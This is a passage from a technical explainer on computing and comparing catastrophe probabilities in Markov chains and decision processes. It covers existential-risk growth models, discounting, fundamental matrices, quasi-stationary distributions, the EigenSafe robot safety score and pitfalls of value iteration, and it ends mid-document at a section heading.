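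### Survival and the growth of technology

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies the finite-sum condition to civilisation as a whole. It defines catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, and counts only catastrophes that people cause. It cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year. Including even this hazard would give every policy an ultimate catastrophe probability of 1, because any constant hazard, however small, accumulates without limit.

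They begin with a model in which the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A, which grows forever. The cumulative hazard is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

H = ∫ δ(A) / (speed of growth at A) dA.

If H is finite, faster growth reduces it, because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level. If H is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that. Stopping growth holds the hazard at a positive value, which makes catastrophe certain even if it was avoidable before.

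This model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. For that, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. Technology grows at a constant rate g, and sets the most that people could consume. The planner chooses the fraction x that they actually consume, and the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1,

where δ̄ is a positive constant. More technology raises the hazard if x stays the same, and a lower x reduces it. The condition β > α means that a society could hold its consumption steady, spend all further growth on safety, and so make the hazard fall. The condition β > 1 means that safety efforts have diminishing returns.

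The planner maximises expected utility, discounted at a rate ρ. The utility of consuming C is (C^(1−κ) − 1)/(1 − κ), or log C if κ = 1. The number κ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner write it as γ.)

While people are poor, the best plan may be to sacrifice nothing, and the hazard rises with technology. Later the planner gives up a growing share of consumption. What happens to the hazard in the long run depends on κ:

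- If κ > 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially, at the rate (β − α)(κ − 1)g/(β + κ − 1). H is finite.
- If κ = 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t. H is infinite, as in the discrete example with hazards 1/(n + 1).
- If κ < 1, the hazard settles at a positive constant, and H is again infinite.

Long-run survival is therefore possible exactly when κ > 1. Giving up 1 per cent of consumption reduces utility by an amount proportional to C^(1−κ), and the benefit is proportional to the hazard multiplied by the value of civilisation's future. If κ > 1, utility has a ceiling, so as consumption grows, the value of the future levels off while the utility loss shrinks towards zero. The planner keeps giving up consumption for safety until the hazard has fallen in proportion to that loss. If κ < 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the loss, and the hazard stops falling. The discount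 rate does not affect this threshold, so survival is possible even under a planner who cares little about the distant future.

In a simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner with κ = 1.5, g = 0.02 and a present hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the hazard rises for about another 25 years and then falls. The probability of surviving forever is about 65 per cent, which corresponds to a remaining cumulative hazard H of about 0.43. They chose some of the parameters to make the pattern easy to see, so these results are not a forecast. If technology jumps ahead by ten years in this simulation, the jump removes ten years of hazard from H and raises the survival probability by about 0.7 percentage points.

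The jump looks good because it is scored by the ultimate probability of catastrophe. But it also brings forward the years of highest hazard. The hazard immediately rises from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent a year, which raises the chance of catastrophe within the next 20 years. Someone who cares about those 20 years should oppose the jump, even though it lowers the ultimate probability.

Scoring by mean time to catastrophe can also change which policy ranks higher. If κ < 1, catastrophe is certain whether technology grows or stands still, so the ultimate probability is the same for both. But a society that stagnates at a low level of technology may face a tiny constant hazard and last for a very long time on average. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that acceleration can then shorten civilisation's life expectancy.

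The argument for acceleration also depends on safety keeping pace with technology. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is technology multiplied by a safety factor, (1 + t)⁻², that improves over time regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology grows like (1 + t)^0.5, H equals 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, H is infinite and catastrophe is certain. In the main model, the planner prevents this by adjusting x to the technology, but actual governments may not respond so well.

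A further assumption is that danger comes from having a technology, but it may come from developing it. If each new step carries a fixed risk however quickly people take it, speed makes no difference to H, and stopping is the safest course. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a hazard proportional to the speed of growth raised to a power ζ. With x held fixed, acceleration then lowers H if ζ < 1 and raises it if ζ > 1. Acceleration can reduce risk more easily when there is an optimal planner, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their model exaggerates one reason for this by assuming that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once.

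The philosopher David Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model by Aschenbrenner alone. According to an online *Summary* of his argument, that version made consumption the source of risk, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. In the 2024 model, technology raises the hazard directly, which answers this objection, but the model still relies on optimal policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revision under the same title, state the conclusion in terms of the growth rate that minimises risk. They find that this rate is typically positive and may easily be high, because stagnation is not safe when some risky technology already exists.

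### Discounting as a random end date

The discount factor γ can look like a matter of taste, but the discounted score is also an ordinary probability. Suppose that the decision-maker's interest in the process ends at a random time. Let L be the last period that matters to her, with P(L ≥ n) = γⁿ, and suppose that L is independent of the process. A catastrophe in period n matters only if L ≥ n, so

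P(τ ≤ L) = P(τ = 0) + γP(τ = 1) + γ²P(τ = 2) + … = E[γ^τ].

The discounted score is the probability that the catastrophe happens before she stops caring. The number of periods she cares about, L, has mean γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 for γ = 0.9 and 19 for γ = 0.95. Policies A and B have equal discounted scores at γ = 10/11, where the mean is 10 periods, close to the fixed horizon at which their ranking reverses.

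Ermolieva, Ermoliev and colleagues, in *Discounting and Catastrophic Risk Management*, prove the same equivalence for a stream of values V₀, V₁, V₂, …, such as the yearly benefits of a flood defence. If the discount factors dₜ start at 1 and fall towards 0, there is a random end date L with P(L ≥ t) = dₜ. The undiscounted sum up to L includes Vₜ with probability dₜ, so its average equals the discounted sum.

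They use this to show how short an ordinary financial horizon is. A discount rate of 3.3 per cent a year corresponds to a mean end date about 30 years away, and 5 per cent to one about 20 years away. They give the example of a nuclear plant that takes six years to build, runs for 40 and then needs 70 years of decommissioning. At 5 per cent, most of that life lies beyond the mean end date.

Discounting greatly lowers the score of a rare disaster. With a constant yearly hazard p and a discount rate r, so that γ = 1/(1 + r), the discounted score simplifies to p/(p + r). A flood with a 1 in 300 chance each year is certain to happen eventually, but at a discount rate of 3.3 per cent it scores only about 0.09.

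Ermolieva and colleagues conclude that analysts should derive the discount factors from the arrival times of the catastrophes themselves instead of taking the rate from financial markets. This conclusion does not follow from the equivalence alone. Someone with a 30-year interest could accept what a rate of 3.3 per cent implies, but a public body responsible for a river valley indefinitely would find it much harder to defend.

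Discount factors derived from the catastrophes change with the decision they are supposed to inform, because a flood defence changes when the first disastrous flood arrives. Ermolieva and colleagues therefore recommend simulating the end date and optimising the decision against those simulations, without fixing a rate in advance. The implied rate declines over time if the end date may come from any of several sources with different hazards, or if a single hazard is uncertain.

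Under this interpretation, it also matters what happens at the end date. If the owner sells the firm, ignoring its later ruin may be reasonable. But if a different disaster kills her, treating her death as a neutral end date leaves out a harm that probably belongs in C.

### When the scores agree

Sometimes none of these choices matters. Suppose policy 1 has a probability P(τ ≤ T) no higher than that of policy 2 at every T. Probabilists then say that the hitting time under policy 1 is stochastically larger. Its ultimate probability is no higher, because that is the limit of P(τ ≤ T). Its mean time is no shorter, because the mean is a sum of the survival probabilities P(τ > n). Its discounted score is no higher for any γ, because

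E[γ^τ] = (1 − γ) × [P(τ ≤ 0) + γP(τ ≤ 1) + γ²P(τ ≤ 2) + …],

which is an average of the finite-horizon probabilities, weighted by the chance that the end date L falls at each horizon.

The same is true of any score that averages a loss that never increases when the catastrophe comes later. The condition is also necessary, because if the two curves cross, the ranking of the policies by finite-horizon probability reverses at the crossing.

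Hazards are an exception, because a policy can be safer at every horizon and still have the largest single hazard. Suppose policy 1 has hazards of 0 and 0.6 in two periods, policy 2 has a hazard of 0.5 in both, and neither carries any risk afterwards. The probabilities of catastrophe by the end of each period are 0 and 0.6 under policy 1, and 0.5 and 0.75 under policy 2. Conversely, a policy with a lower hazard in every period does have a higher survival probability at every horizon, because survival is the product of the factors 1 − qₙ.

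We can sometimes establish the ordering without calculating either curve. If a reserve that starts at 3 units and one that starts at 2 have the same sequence of gains and losses, the larger stays one unit ahead until the smaller runs out, so it can never run out first. Sharing the sequence doesn't change either reserve's own probabilities, so the larger one has the lower P(τ ≤ T) at every T. A similar argument shows that raising the chance of a gain from 0.6 to 0.7 helps at every horizon. In each period, both reserves use the same random number between 0 and 1, and each gains if the number is below its own chance of a gain. The reserve with the higher chance therefore gains whenever the other does.

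## How is the hitting probability of a fixed policy computed?

Under a fixed stationary policy, the process is an ordinary Markov chain, and its hitting probabilities solve a system of linear equations, one for each state.

### Conditioning on the first step

A process that starts in C has already hit it, so h(x) = 1 there. A process that starts outside C first moves to some state y, with probability P(x, y). By the Markov property, its chance of hitting C from then on is h(y). Averaging over the possible first steps gives

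h(x) = 1 for x in C,
h(x) = Σ P(x, y) h(y) for x outside C, where the sum runs over all states y.

For the reserve, h(0) = 1 and h(i) = 0.6 h(i + 1) + 0.4 h(i − 1) at every level i ≥ 1. To solve this, try h(i) = rⁱ. The equation becomes r = 0.6r² + 0.4, which has the roots 1 and 2/3. Every solution with h(0) = 1 is a combination of the two:

h(i) = c + (1 − c)(2/3)ⁱ, for some number c.

With c = 0, the probability of ruin from 2 units is (2/3)² = 4/9. With c = 1/2, it is 0.722, and with c = 1, ruin is certain from every level. The equations allow all three solutions because they only require the value at each level to agree with the values at its neighbours. The solution with c = 1 therefore satisfies the equations even though ruin is not actually certain from every level.

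### Why the smallest solution is the right one

The hitting probability is the minimal solution, meaning that any other non-negative solution g has g(x) ≥ h(x) in every state. Richard Weber's lecture notes *Markov Chains* (2011) prove this by substituting the equation into itself:

1. Start outside C. The first step either enters C, where g = 1, or leads to a state y outside C. So g(x) is the probability that τ = 1 plus the sum of P(x, y) g(y) over the states y outside C.
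2. Replace each g(y) in that sum by its own equation. This splits off the probability that τ = 2 and leaves a sum over paths that have stayed outside C for two periods.
3. After n substitutions, g(x) = P(τ ≤ n) + Rₙ. The remainder Rₙ is the average of g(Xₙ), counting paths that have already hit C as 0.
4. Since g is never negative, neither is Rₙ, so g(x) ≥ P(τ ≤ n) for every n. As n grows, the right-hand side rises to h(x).

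The lecture notes *Hitting times and Hitting Probabilities* show that g(x) equals h(x) plus the limit of the remainder Rₙ. A solution is therefore the true hitting probability exactly when this limit is zero.

Starting from 2 units, the reserve is ruined within two periods with probability 0.16, back at 2 with probability 0.48, and at 4 with probability 0.36. For the solution (2/3)ⁱ, the remainder is 0.48 × 4/9 + 0.36 × 16/81 = 0.284, and 0.16 + 0.284 = 0.444, which matches (2/3)². This remainder tends to 0 because surviving reserves drift upwards to levels where (2/3)ⁱ is tiny. For the solution that equals 1 everywhere, the remainder is the probability of having survived so far, which tends to 5/9.

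We can rewrite the general solution as (2/3)ⁱ + c(1 − (2/3)ⁱ), which is the probability of ruin plus c times the probability of surviving forever. So c is how much of the survival probability is wrongly added to the probability of ruin, and the minimal solution has c = 0.

### Odds that depend on the level

The same approach works when the chance of a gain, pᵢ, varies with the level i. Let qᵢ = 1 − pᵢ, and let uᵢ = h(i − 1) − h(i) be the amount by which one more unit reduces the risk. The first-step equation then becomes pᵢuᵢ₊₁ = qᵢuᵢ, so each reduction is the previous one multiplied by qᵢ/pᵢ. Define γ₀ = 1 and γⱼ = (q₁ … qⱼ)/(p₁ … pⱼ). *IB Markov Chains* shows that the minimal solution is

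h(i) = (γᵢ + γᵢ₊₁ + …) / (γ₀ + γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

if the sum in the denominator is finite, and h(i) = 1 if it is infinite.

A reserve can therefore be more likely to gain than to lose at every level and still be certain to run out. Suppose qᵢ/pᵢ = i/(i + 1), so that the chance of a gain is 2/3 at level 1, 3/5 at level 2 and 4/7 at level 3. Then γⱼ = 1/(j + 1), the sum is infinite, and ruin is certain. If the ratio is instead (i/(i + 1))², the advantage still shrinks towards zero, but the sum is finite and the probability of ruin from 2 units is 0.24.

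### A ceiling and the fundamental matrix

Suppose now that the owners close the business and keep the money as soon as the reserve reaches 4 units. Level 4 becomes a safe absorbing state. Its first-step equation is h(4) = h(4), which is true of any number, so a finite chain can have several solutions too. Minimality gives h(4) = 0. In general, we can first find all the states from which no path leads to C and set h = 0 there. In a finite chain, the remaining equations then have only one solution. Here they are

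h(1) = 0.4 + 0.6 h(2), h(2) = 0.4 h(1) + 0.6 h(3), h(3) = 0.4 h(2).

Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives h(2) = 0.16 + 0.48 h(2), so h(2) = 4/13, or about 0.308. The ceiling lowers the risk from 0.444 because reserves that reach 4 can no longer go on to lose everything.

A matrix calculation gives this answer and several others at once. Let Q contain the transition probabilities among levels 1, 2 and 3 only:

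| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The entry of Qⁿ in row x and column y is the probability that a reserve that starts at x is at y after n periods and has not yet reached 0 or 4. Adding these probabilities over all n, including n = 0, gives the expected number of periods that the reserve spends at y. The sum is

N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹,

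where I is the identity matrix, because multiplying the sum by I − Q cancels every term except I. This is the fundamental matrix. For the reserve with a ceiling, it is as follows, with the row totals added:

| Start | Periods at 1 | Periods at 2 | Periods at 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.462 | 1.154 | 0.692 | 3.308 |
| 2 | 0.769 | 1.923 | 1.154 | 3.846 |
| 3 | 0.308 | 0.769 | 1.462 | 2.538 |

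For a start at level 2, the expected periods at each level add up to about 3.85, which is the mean time until the business is ruined or exits safely. Ruin can happen only from level 1, where the business spends 0.769 periods on average and has a 0.4 chance of ruin in each, so the probability of ruin is 0.769 × 0.4 = 0.308. The probability of a safe exit is 1.154 × 0.6 = 0.692.

Dividing an entry by the diagonal entry in its column gives the probability of ever visiting that column's level. Starting from 2 units, the reserve falls to 1 at some point with probability 0.769/1.462 = 0.526. This works because the expected number of periods at level 1 is the probability of reaching that level multiplied by the expected number of periods there when starting from it.

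Kemeny and Snell (1976) based *Finite Markov Chains* on fundamental matrices rather than the eigenvalue theory used in earlier accounts, because they found the matrix formulas simpler. They thought the formulas were probably simpler because the fundamental matrix has a direct probabilistic meaning.

A ceiling can also be used to approximate an infinite chain. With a ceiling at M, the chance of ruin from level i is ((2/3)ⁱ − (2/3)ᴹ)/(1 − (2/3)ᴹ). For i = 2 this is 0.435 with a ceiling at 10 and 0.4443 with a ceiling at 20, close to the true 0.4444. In any such chain with steps of one unit, the approximation approaches the true value as the ceiling rises. This is because a path that ends in ruin gets there in finitely many steps, so it has a highest level, and any ceiling above that level leaves the path unchanged.

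### Ruin before a deadline

For a finite horizon, let hₙ(x) be the probability that τ ≤ n. It is 1 on C for every n. Outside C, h₀(x) = 0 and

hₙ₊₁(x) = Σ P(x, y) hₙ(y).

Each round of averaging adds one period to the deadline. Without the ceiling, the reserve gives these values:

| Deadline | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
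| 3 | 0.496 | 0.16 | 0.064 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.496 | 0.2368 | 0.064 | 0.0256 |

The last entry for a start at 2 is 0.4 × 0.496 + 0.6 × 0.064 = 0.2368. The starting values determine all later values, so there is no need to select a minimal solution. If the policy changes over time, the calculation runs backwards from the deadline, using each period's transition matrix.

As n grows, hₙ rises towards the true hitting probability, provided the calculation starts from 0 outside C. If it starts from 1 everywhere, it returns 1 in every round, because 1 already solves the equations, and nothing in the output shows that this is wrong.

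### Mean times, costs and discounted scores

Let k(x) be the mean of τ from state x. It is 0 on C. Outside C, one period passes and the process then waits for k(y) more on average, so

k(x) = 1 + Σ P(x, y) k(y).

The expected hitting time is again the minimal non-negative solution of its equations, with infinity allowed as a value, and the proof is nearly the same. If a reserve gains one unit with probability 0.4 and loses one with probability 0.6 each period, the solution is k(i) = 5i, so a reserve that starts with 2 units lasts 10 periods on average. For the original reserve, which tends to gain, every finite solution becomes negative at high levels. The minimal non-negative solution is therefore infinite, which is correct because the reserve has a positive probability of never running out.

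The 1 in this equation counts each period. Replacing it with f(x), the cost of a period in state x, gives the expected total cost before τ. In a finite chain that is certain to stop, this is the fundamental matrix multiplied by the list of costs. Suppose the reserve with a ceiling needs an emergency loan costing £10 for every period at level 1. Starting from 2 units, it spends an expected 0.769 periods at level 1, so the expected cost is 0.769 × £10 = £7.69.

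Pollett (2004), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of the Total Cost*, treats such costs in continuous time. In one example, the cost is the time the water in a dam spends below a given level before the dam is full or empty. In a simulated run, the dam took about 3,547 weeks to become full or empty, and the water was below the level for about 224 of them. In an epidemic, adding up the number of infected cells until the infection ends gives the total amount of infection. These totals distinguish between paths with the same τ, which a catastrophe functional cannot do.

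The discounted score d(x) = E[γ^τ] has an equation of its own. It is 1 on C, and elsewhere

d(x) = γ Σ P(x, y) d(y).

If γ is below 1, only one bounded function solves the discounted equation, because each substitution multiplies the remainder by another factor of γ. This rules out the false solution that equals 1 everywhere. However, the discounted solution is a different number from the hitting probability. For the reserve without a ceiling, starting from 2 units, it is 0.239 when γ = 0.9 and 0.310 when γ = 0.95.

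### When the mean time is finite

If h(x) < 1, then τ is infinite with positive probability, so its mean is infinite. In an infinite chain, the mean can be infinite even when h(x) = 1. For example, a reserve that gains or loses with equal probability is certain to run out, but its mean time to ruin is infinite. In a finite chain, the mean time is finite exactly when h(x) = 1.

Suppose that h(x) = 1 and that x is outside C. The proof has two steps:

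1. Let R be the set of states that the process can reach from x without passing through C, including x. If h(y) were below 1 for some y in R, the process could go to y and then never hit C, which would make h(x) less than 1. So h(y) = 1 for every y in R.
2. A path therefore leads from each y in R to C. Since R is finite, the argument about the reservoir that runs dry applies here too. For some number of periods r and some ε > 0, the process hits C within any r periods with probability at least ε, so the mean time is at most r/ε.

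Sangalli, Quaeghebeur and Krak (2026), in *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, note that the literature often leaves this argument implicit, and give a version that inverts I − Q. That version also needs the fact in step 1, because a matrix of the states that can reach C does not account for time spent in states that cannot reach it.

The mean time to extinction can be finite but very long. Pollett considers a population limited to M individuals, in which births slow down as the population approaches the limit. If the death rate divided by the maximum birth rate is ρ < 1, extinction is certain, but its mean time grows roughly like the Mth power of e^(−(1−ρ))/ρ. For ρ = 1/2 this factor is about 1.21, so with M = 100 the power is about 240 million.

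### The long-run hazard

Even when catastrophe is certain, we can ask how fast the survival probability falls. Suppose, for example, that a firm is either normal or strained until it fails. At each step, a normal firm stays normal with probability 0.95 and becomes strained with probability 0.05. A strained firm returns to normal with probability 0.5, stays strained with probability 0.4 and fails with probability 0.1. Failure is the only state in C.

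The fundamental matrix shows that a firm that starts out normal spends 120 periods in the normal state and 10 in the strained state on average, so its mean time to failure is 130. From the strained state the mean is 110. The hazards in the first few periods depend much more on the start:

| Period | Hazard from normal | Hazard from strained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1000 |
| 2 | 0.0050 | 0.0444 |
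| 3 | 0.0068 | 0.0215 |
| 4 | 0.0074 | 0.0128 |
| 5 | 0.0077 | 0.0096 |

Both columns approach 0.0078. Only strained firms can fail, so the hazard is 0.1 times the share of surviving firms that are strained, and this share approaches a constant.

To find its limit, let a and b be the shares of survivors that are normal and strained, and let ρ be the fraction that survive the next period. If the shares are to stay the same among the survivors, then

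0.95a + 0.5b = ρa, 0.05a + 0.4b = ρb, a + b = 1.

The row (a, b) is a left eigenvector of Q with eigenvalue ρ. Eliminating a and b gives ρ² − 1.35ρ + 0.355 = 0, so ρ is 0.9922 or 0.3578. The smaller root would make one of the shares negative, so ρ = 0.9922. Then a = 0.922 and b = 0.078, and the long-run hazard is 1 − 0.9922 = 0.0078.

These shares form the quasi-stationary distribution. According to *On quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic rumor models* (2025), the idea goes back to Wright's work on gene frequencies and Yaglom's on dying family lines, and Bartlett introduced the name. Bartlett studied it because a population may take so long to die out that its behaviour until then is worth studying.

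A firm drawn at random from this distribution survives n periods with probability exactly ρⁿ, so its mean time to failure is 1/(1 − ρ), about 128 periods. For other starts, the smaller eigenvalue adds a correction that soon disappears:

- From normal, P(τ > n) = 1.012 × 0.9922ⁿ − 0.012 × 0.3578ⁿ.
- From strained, P(τ > n) = 0.855 × 0.9922ⁿ + 0.145 × 0.3578ⁿ.

In the long run, the starting state therefore changes the probability of survival only by a constant factor. At any distant date, a firm that is strained now is about 84 per cent as likely to have survived as one that is normal now.

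*Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013) states the general theorem that if every surviving state of a finite chain can lead to every other before the process hits C, there is exactly one quasi-stationary distribution, and its eigenvalue ρ is the largest. Under the theorem, the survivors also approach this distribution from any start, but this holds only if they do not move in a cycle. The reserve with a ceiling does move in a cycle. If it starts at 2 units and survives, it is at level 2 in every even period and at 1 or 3 in every odd one, so its chance of reaching 0 or 4 in the next period alternates between 0 and 0.52 forever.

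If some surviving states cannot lead back to others, the survival probability may not decay at the same rate from every starting state. *Quasi-stationarity and quasi-ergodicity for discrete-time Markov chains with absorbing boundaries moving periodically* (2017) gives each group of mutually reachable states its own largest eigenvalue. Suppose a firm joins one of two markets permanently and survives each period with probability 0.99 in one and 0.90 in the other. The largest eigenvalue of the whole chain is 0.99, which does not describe survival in the worse market.

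A safe absorbing state causes a similar problem. If it counts as a surviving state, it contributes an eigenvalue of 1, even if the process almost never reaches it. A policy that destroys a firm in the first period with probability 0.999 and is safe after that would have a perfect long-run score.

Even without these complications, the long-run hazard can rank two policies differently from a short-run score. Suppose a strained firm adopts a gentler rescue plan, under which it recovers with probability 0.2, stays strained with probability 0.75 and fails with probability 0.05. The long-run hazard rises from 0.0078 to 0.0086 because firms stay strained longer. But for a firm strained today, the gentler plan lowers the probability of failure by any deadline up to 8 periods and raises it for deadlines of 9 periods or more.

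### EigenSafe

In *EigenSafe*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) use the largest eigenvalue, ρ, as a safety score for robots. They point out that a robot exposed to random disturbances usually has zero probability of staying safe forever, whatever state it starts in. The ultimate hitting probability is then 1 everywhere and cannot guide the robot. But ρ still measures how fast the survival probability falls, and a higher ρ means a slower fall.

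A second score applies to individual states and actions. For a given policy, let ψ(x, u) be proportional to the chance of surviving to a distant date after taking action u in state x. This is the general form of the 84 per cent comparison between the strained and normal firms. It satisfies

ρ ψ(x, u) = average of ψ(x′, u′) over the next state x′ and next action u′,

with ψ = 0 after a failure. For a robot with cameras and many joints, nobody can write down the matrix, so Jang and colleagues train a neural network to represent ψ. They take recorded transitions and adjust ρ and ψ to make the two sides of the equation as nearly equal as possible.

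Every eigenvalue solves this equation. Jang and colleagues use power iteration to explain why training should settle on the largest. This method applies the averaging step repeatedly and rescales the result each time, so the components that belong to smaller eigenvalues shrink relative to the component that belongs to the largest. They also penalise negative values of ψ because, under their assumptions, only the largest eigenvalue has a function that is positive throughout the safe region. Discounting would give the equation a unique solution, but they avoid it because they think it can weaken the resulting safety guarantees.

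Jang and colleagues first tested the method on four simulated tasks, in which a policy had to earn rewards while keeping ρ above a target of 1. A running robot had to keep its body low, a hopping robot had to keep its body high, a lander had to stay within limits on speed and tilt, and a four-legged robot had to carry a ball on a plate without dropping it. They compared the method with one algorithm that ignored safety and two that took it into account. They report that the method achieved a better balance between reward and time to first failure in all four tasks, using four training runs for each.

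These episodes lasted at most 200 or 400 steps, so they mainly tested safety over that range. A hazard of 1 in 10,000 per step would cause a failure in only about 4 per cent of 400-step episodes, but over 100,000 steps it would make failure almost certain. The experiments show that the score can help train a policy, but they only weakly test whether the learned ρ matches the true long-run rate.

In the second experiment, a robotic arm had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan without spilling any or hitting anything. Jang and colleagues collected 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failures, and trained a policy to imitate them. At each step this policy proposed 50 actions, ψ ranked them, and the arm carried out the action at a chosen rank.

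Choosing the tenth-best action worked better than choosing the top one. Jang and colleagues explain that the highest scores can go to actions unlike any in the data, where the network's estimates are unreliable. With the tenth-best action, the arm also did better than a policy trained only on the successful demonstrations. In a run without the filter, ψ fell sharply when the arm had a poor grip on the bowl, before any almonds spilled.

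Each setting had only 20 trials. If the true success rate is 80 per cent, the observed rate will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, so modest differences between settings could be due to chance. The eigenvalue also described the behaviour in the recorded demonstrations, because training used the demonstrators' actions, so it was not the failure rate of the arm with the filter switched on. Jang and colleagues add that the method needs examples of failure, may wrongly classify unfamiliar states as safe, and can overestimate safety while the policy is still changing.

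### Continuous time

A continuous-time chain waits in state x for an exponentially distributed time with rate q(x) and mean 1/q(x), then jumps. If q(x, y) is the rate of jumps from x to y, the next state is y with probability q(x, y)/q(x), as *On the Construction Problem for Markov Chains* explains. The successive states form a discrete-time chain called the jump chain.

Whether a path ever enters C depends only on which states it visits, not on how long it stays in each. The continuous-time chain therefore has the same hitting probabilities as its jump chain, and the first-step equations apply without change. In an infinite state space, this assumes that the process cannot make infinitely many jumps in a finite time, since the jump chain does not determine what happens after that.

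Mean times do depend on the waiting. The equation becomes

k(x) = 1/q(x) + Σ (q(x, y)/q(x)) k(y), where the sum runs over states y other than x.

Suppose that, for the reserve with a ceiling, the average wait before each gain or loss is one day at levels 2 and 3 but ten days at level 1. The probability of ruin from 2 units is still 4/13, but the mean time until the business ends rises from 3.85 days to 0.769 × 10 + 1.923 + 1.154, or about 10.8 days.

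A finite continuous-time chain that starts from its quasi-stationary distribution has an exponential survival time, with P(τ > t) = exp(−λt) for some rate λ. *Probabilistic Non-asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Algorithms* (2018) applies this result to deadlock, in which computer processes wait for each other and none can proceed. The rate λ depends on how long the chain waits in each state, so it cannot be computed from the jump chain alone.

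## How is the policy least likely to reach the bad set found?

A manager with two possible actions in each of 100 states can choose among 2¹⁰⁰ stationary policies, far too many to evaluate one at a time. Dynamic programming instead finds the best action in each state from the risks of the states that each action may lead to.

### Adding a choice to the one-step equation

Let P_a(x, y) be the probability of moving from x to y under action a, and let m(x) be the smallest hitting probability that any policy can achieve from x. The optimality equation is

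m(x) = 1 for x in C,
m(x) = min over a of Σ P_a(x, y) m(y) for x outside C.

Value iteration starts from m₀, which is 1 on C and 0 elsewhere. It keeps the value 1 on C, and outside C it repeats the step

mₙ₊₁(x) = min over a of Σ P_a(x, y) mₙ(y).

The number mₙ(x) is the smallest achievable probability of hitting C within n periods. If every state has finitely many actions, these numbers rise to m(x), and a policy that takes a minimising action in each state is optimal:

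1. Each round adds a period, so mₙ(x) never falls, and it has a limit m∞(x) because it never exceeds 1. Under any policy, the chance of ever hitting C is at least the chance of hitting it within n periods, which is at least mₙ(x). No policy can therefore do better than m∞(x).
2. Fix a state x outside C. Since it has finitely many actions, some action a gives the minimum in infinitely many rounds. Taking the limit along those rounds gives m∞(x) = Σ P_a(x, y) m∞(y). No other action b gives a lower average in the limit, because Σ P_b(x, y) mₙ(y) is at least mₙ₊₁(x) in every round. So m∞ solves the optimality equation.
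3. Let f be a stationary policy that takes a minimising action for m∞ in every state. Then m∞ solves the first-step equations of the fixed policy f. The hitting probability of f is the minimal solution of those equations, so it is at most m∞(x). By step 1 it is also at least m∞(x), so the two are equal.

Step 1 covers policies that remember the past or choose at random, so neither memory nor randomness can lower the ultimate risk.

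When there is a deadline, a policy can do better by taking the date into account. A manager who can switch between the two rescue plans for the strained firm should use the original plan while at least seven periods remain and the gentler plan for the last six, because by then there is little time to benefit from the original plan's better chance of recovery.

With infinitely many actions, there may be no best policy. Suppose that for every positive whole number k, the manager has an action that ruins the firm with probability 1/k and otherwise makes it safe for good. She can bring the risk as close to 0 as she likes, but whichever k she picks, k + 1 is safer.

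Value iteration can even converge to the wrong number. Suppose she must take out a loan for k periods, with k again unlimited, and ruin is certain when the loan falls due. Every policy leads to ruin with probability 1. But she can always pick a loan that lasts longer than n periods, so mₙ is 0 for every n, and value iteration converges to 0 instead of 1.

### Why maximising is harder

Sometimes an analyst wants the largest hitting probability over all policies. It is an upper bound on the risk of reaching a bad set when nobody knows which policy the manager will follow, and it is the best achievable chance of reaching a desirable set.

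Value iteration still gives the right probability when a maximum replaces the minimum, as long as it starts from 0. But a policy that always takes a maximising action may not be optimal. Suppose a firm wants to find a buyer, and each period it can either sell, which always succeeds, or wait, which changes nothing. The maximum probability of selling is 1, and both actions attain it, because a firm that waits can still sell later. The policy of always waiting therefore uses only maximising actions, even though its probability of selling is 0.

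The same tie is harmless when minimising. Step 3 shows that a policy of minimising actions has a hitting probability no higher than the equation gives, and waiting outside C forever avoids C.

Waiting also creates false solutions. If an attempted sale succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise closes the firm, the equation becomes M = max(0.5, M), which every number from 0.5 to 1 solves. Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, give an example where a false solution assigns 1 to two states whose true maximum is 0.5. They add that a published theorem is wrong on this point.

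### Stopping too soon

A common rule is to stop value iteration once the values change by less than some tolerance. Suppose there is only one action, with a hazard of 0.001 in every period, and the tolerance is also 0.001. The first two values are 0.001 and 0.001999, which differ by 0.000999, so the program stops and returns a risk of about 0.002. The true risk is 1, and getting within 0.001 of it takes 6,905 rounds.

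This error can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the firm can also leave the business, at a one-off risk of 0.1. After two rounds of value iteration, staying seems to carry a risk of only 0.002, so it looks safer than leaving. Leaving does not look safer until the 106th round, yet a manager who stayed forever would be certain to face ruin. Stopping early understates the danger because value iteration approaches the answer from below.

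Haddad and Monmege show the same problem in PRISM, a widely used program for checking probabilistic models. Their chain has 21 states in a row and starts in the middle. Each step after the first takes it one place further out or all the way back to the middle, with equal probability, until it reaches an end. By symmetry, it reaches a given end first with probability 1/2. With a tolerance of 0.001, PRISM stopped after 10 rounds and gave 0.000977. A rule based on relative changes stopped after 780 rounds and gave 0.198. PRISM reported that the calculation had converged and gave no warning.

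### Bounds from both sides

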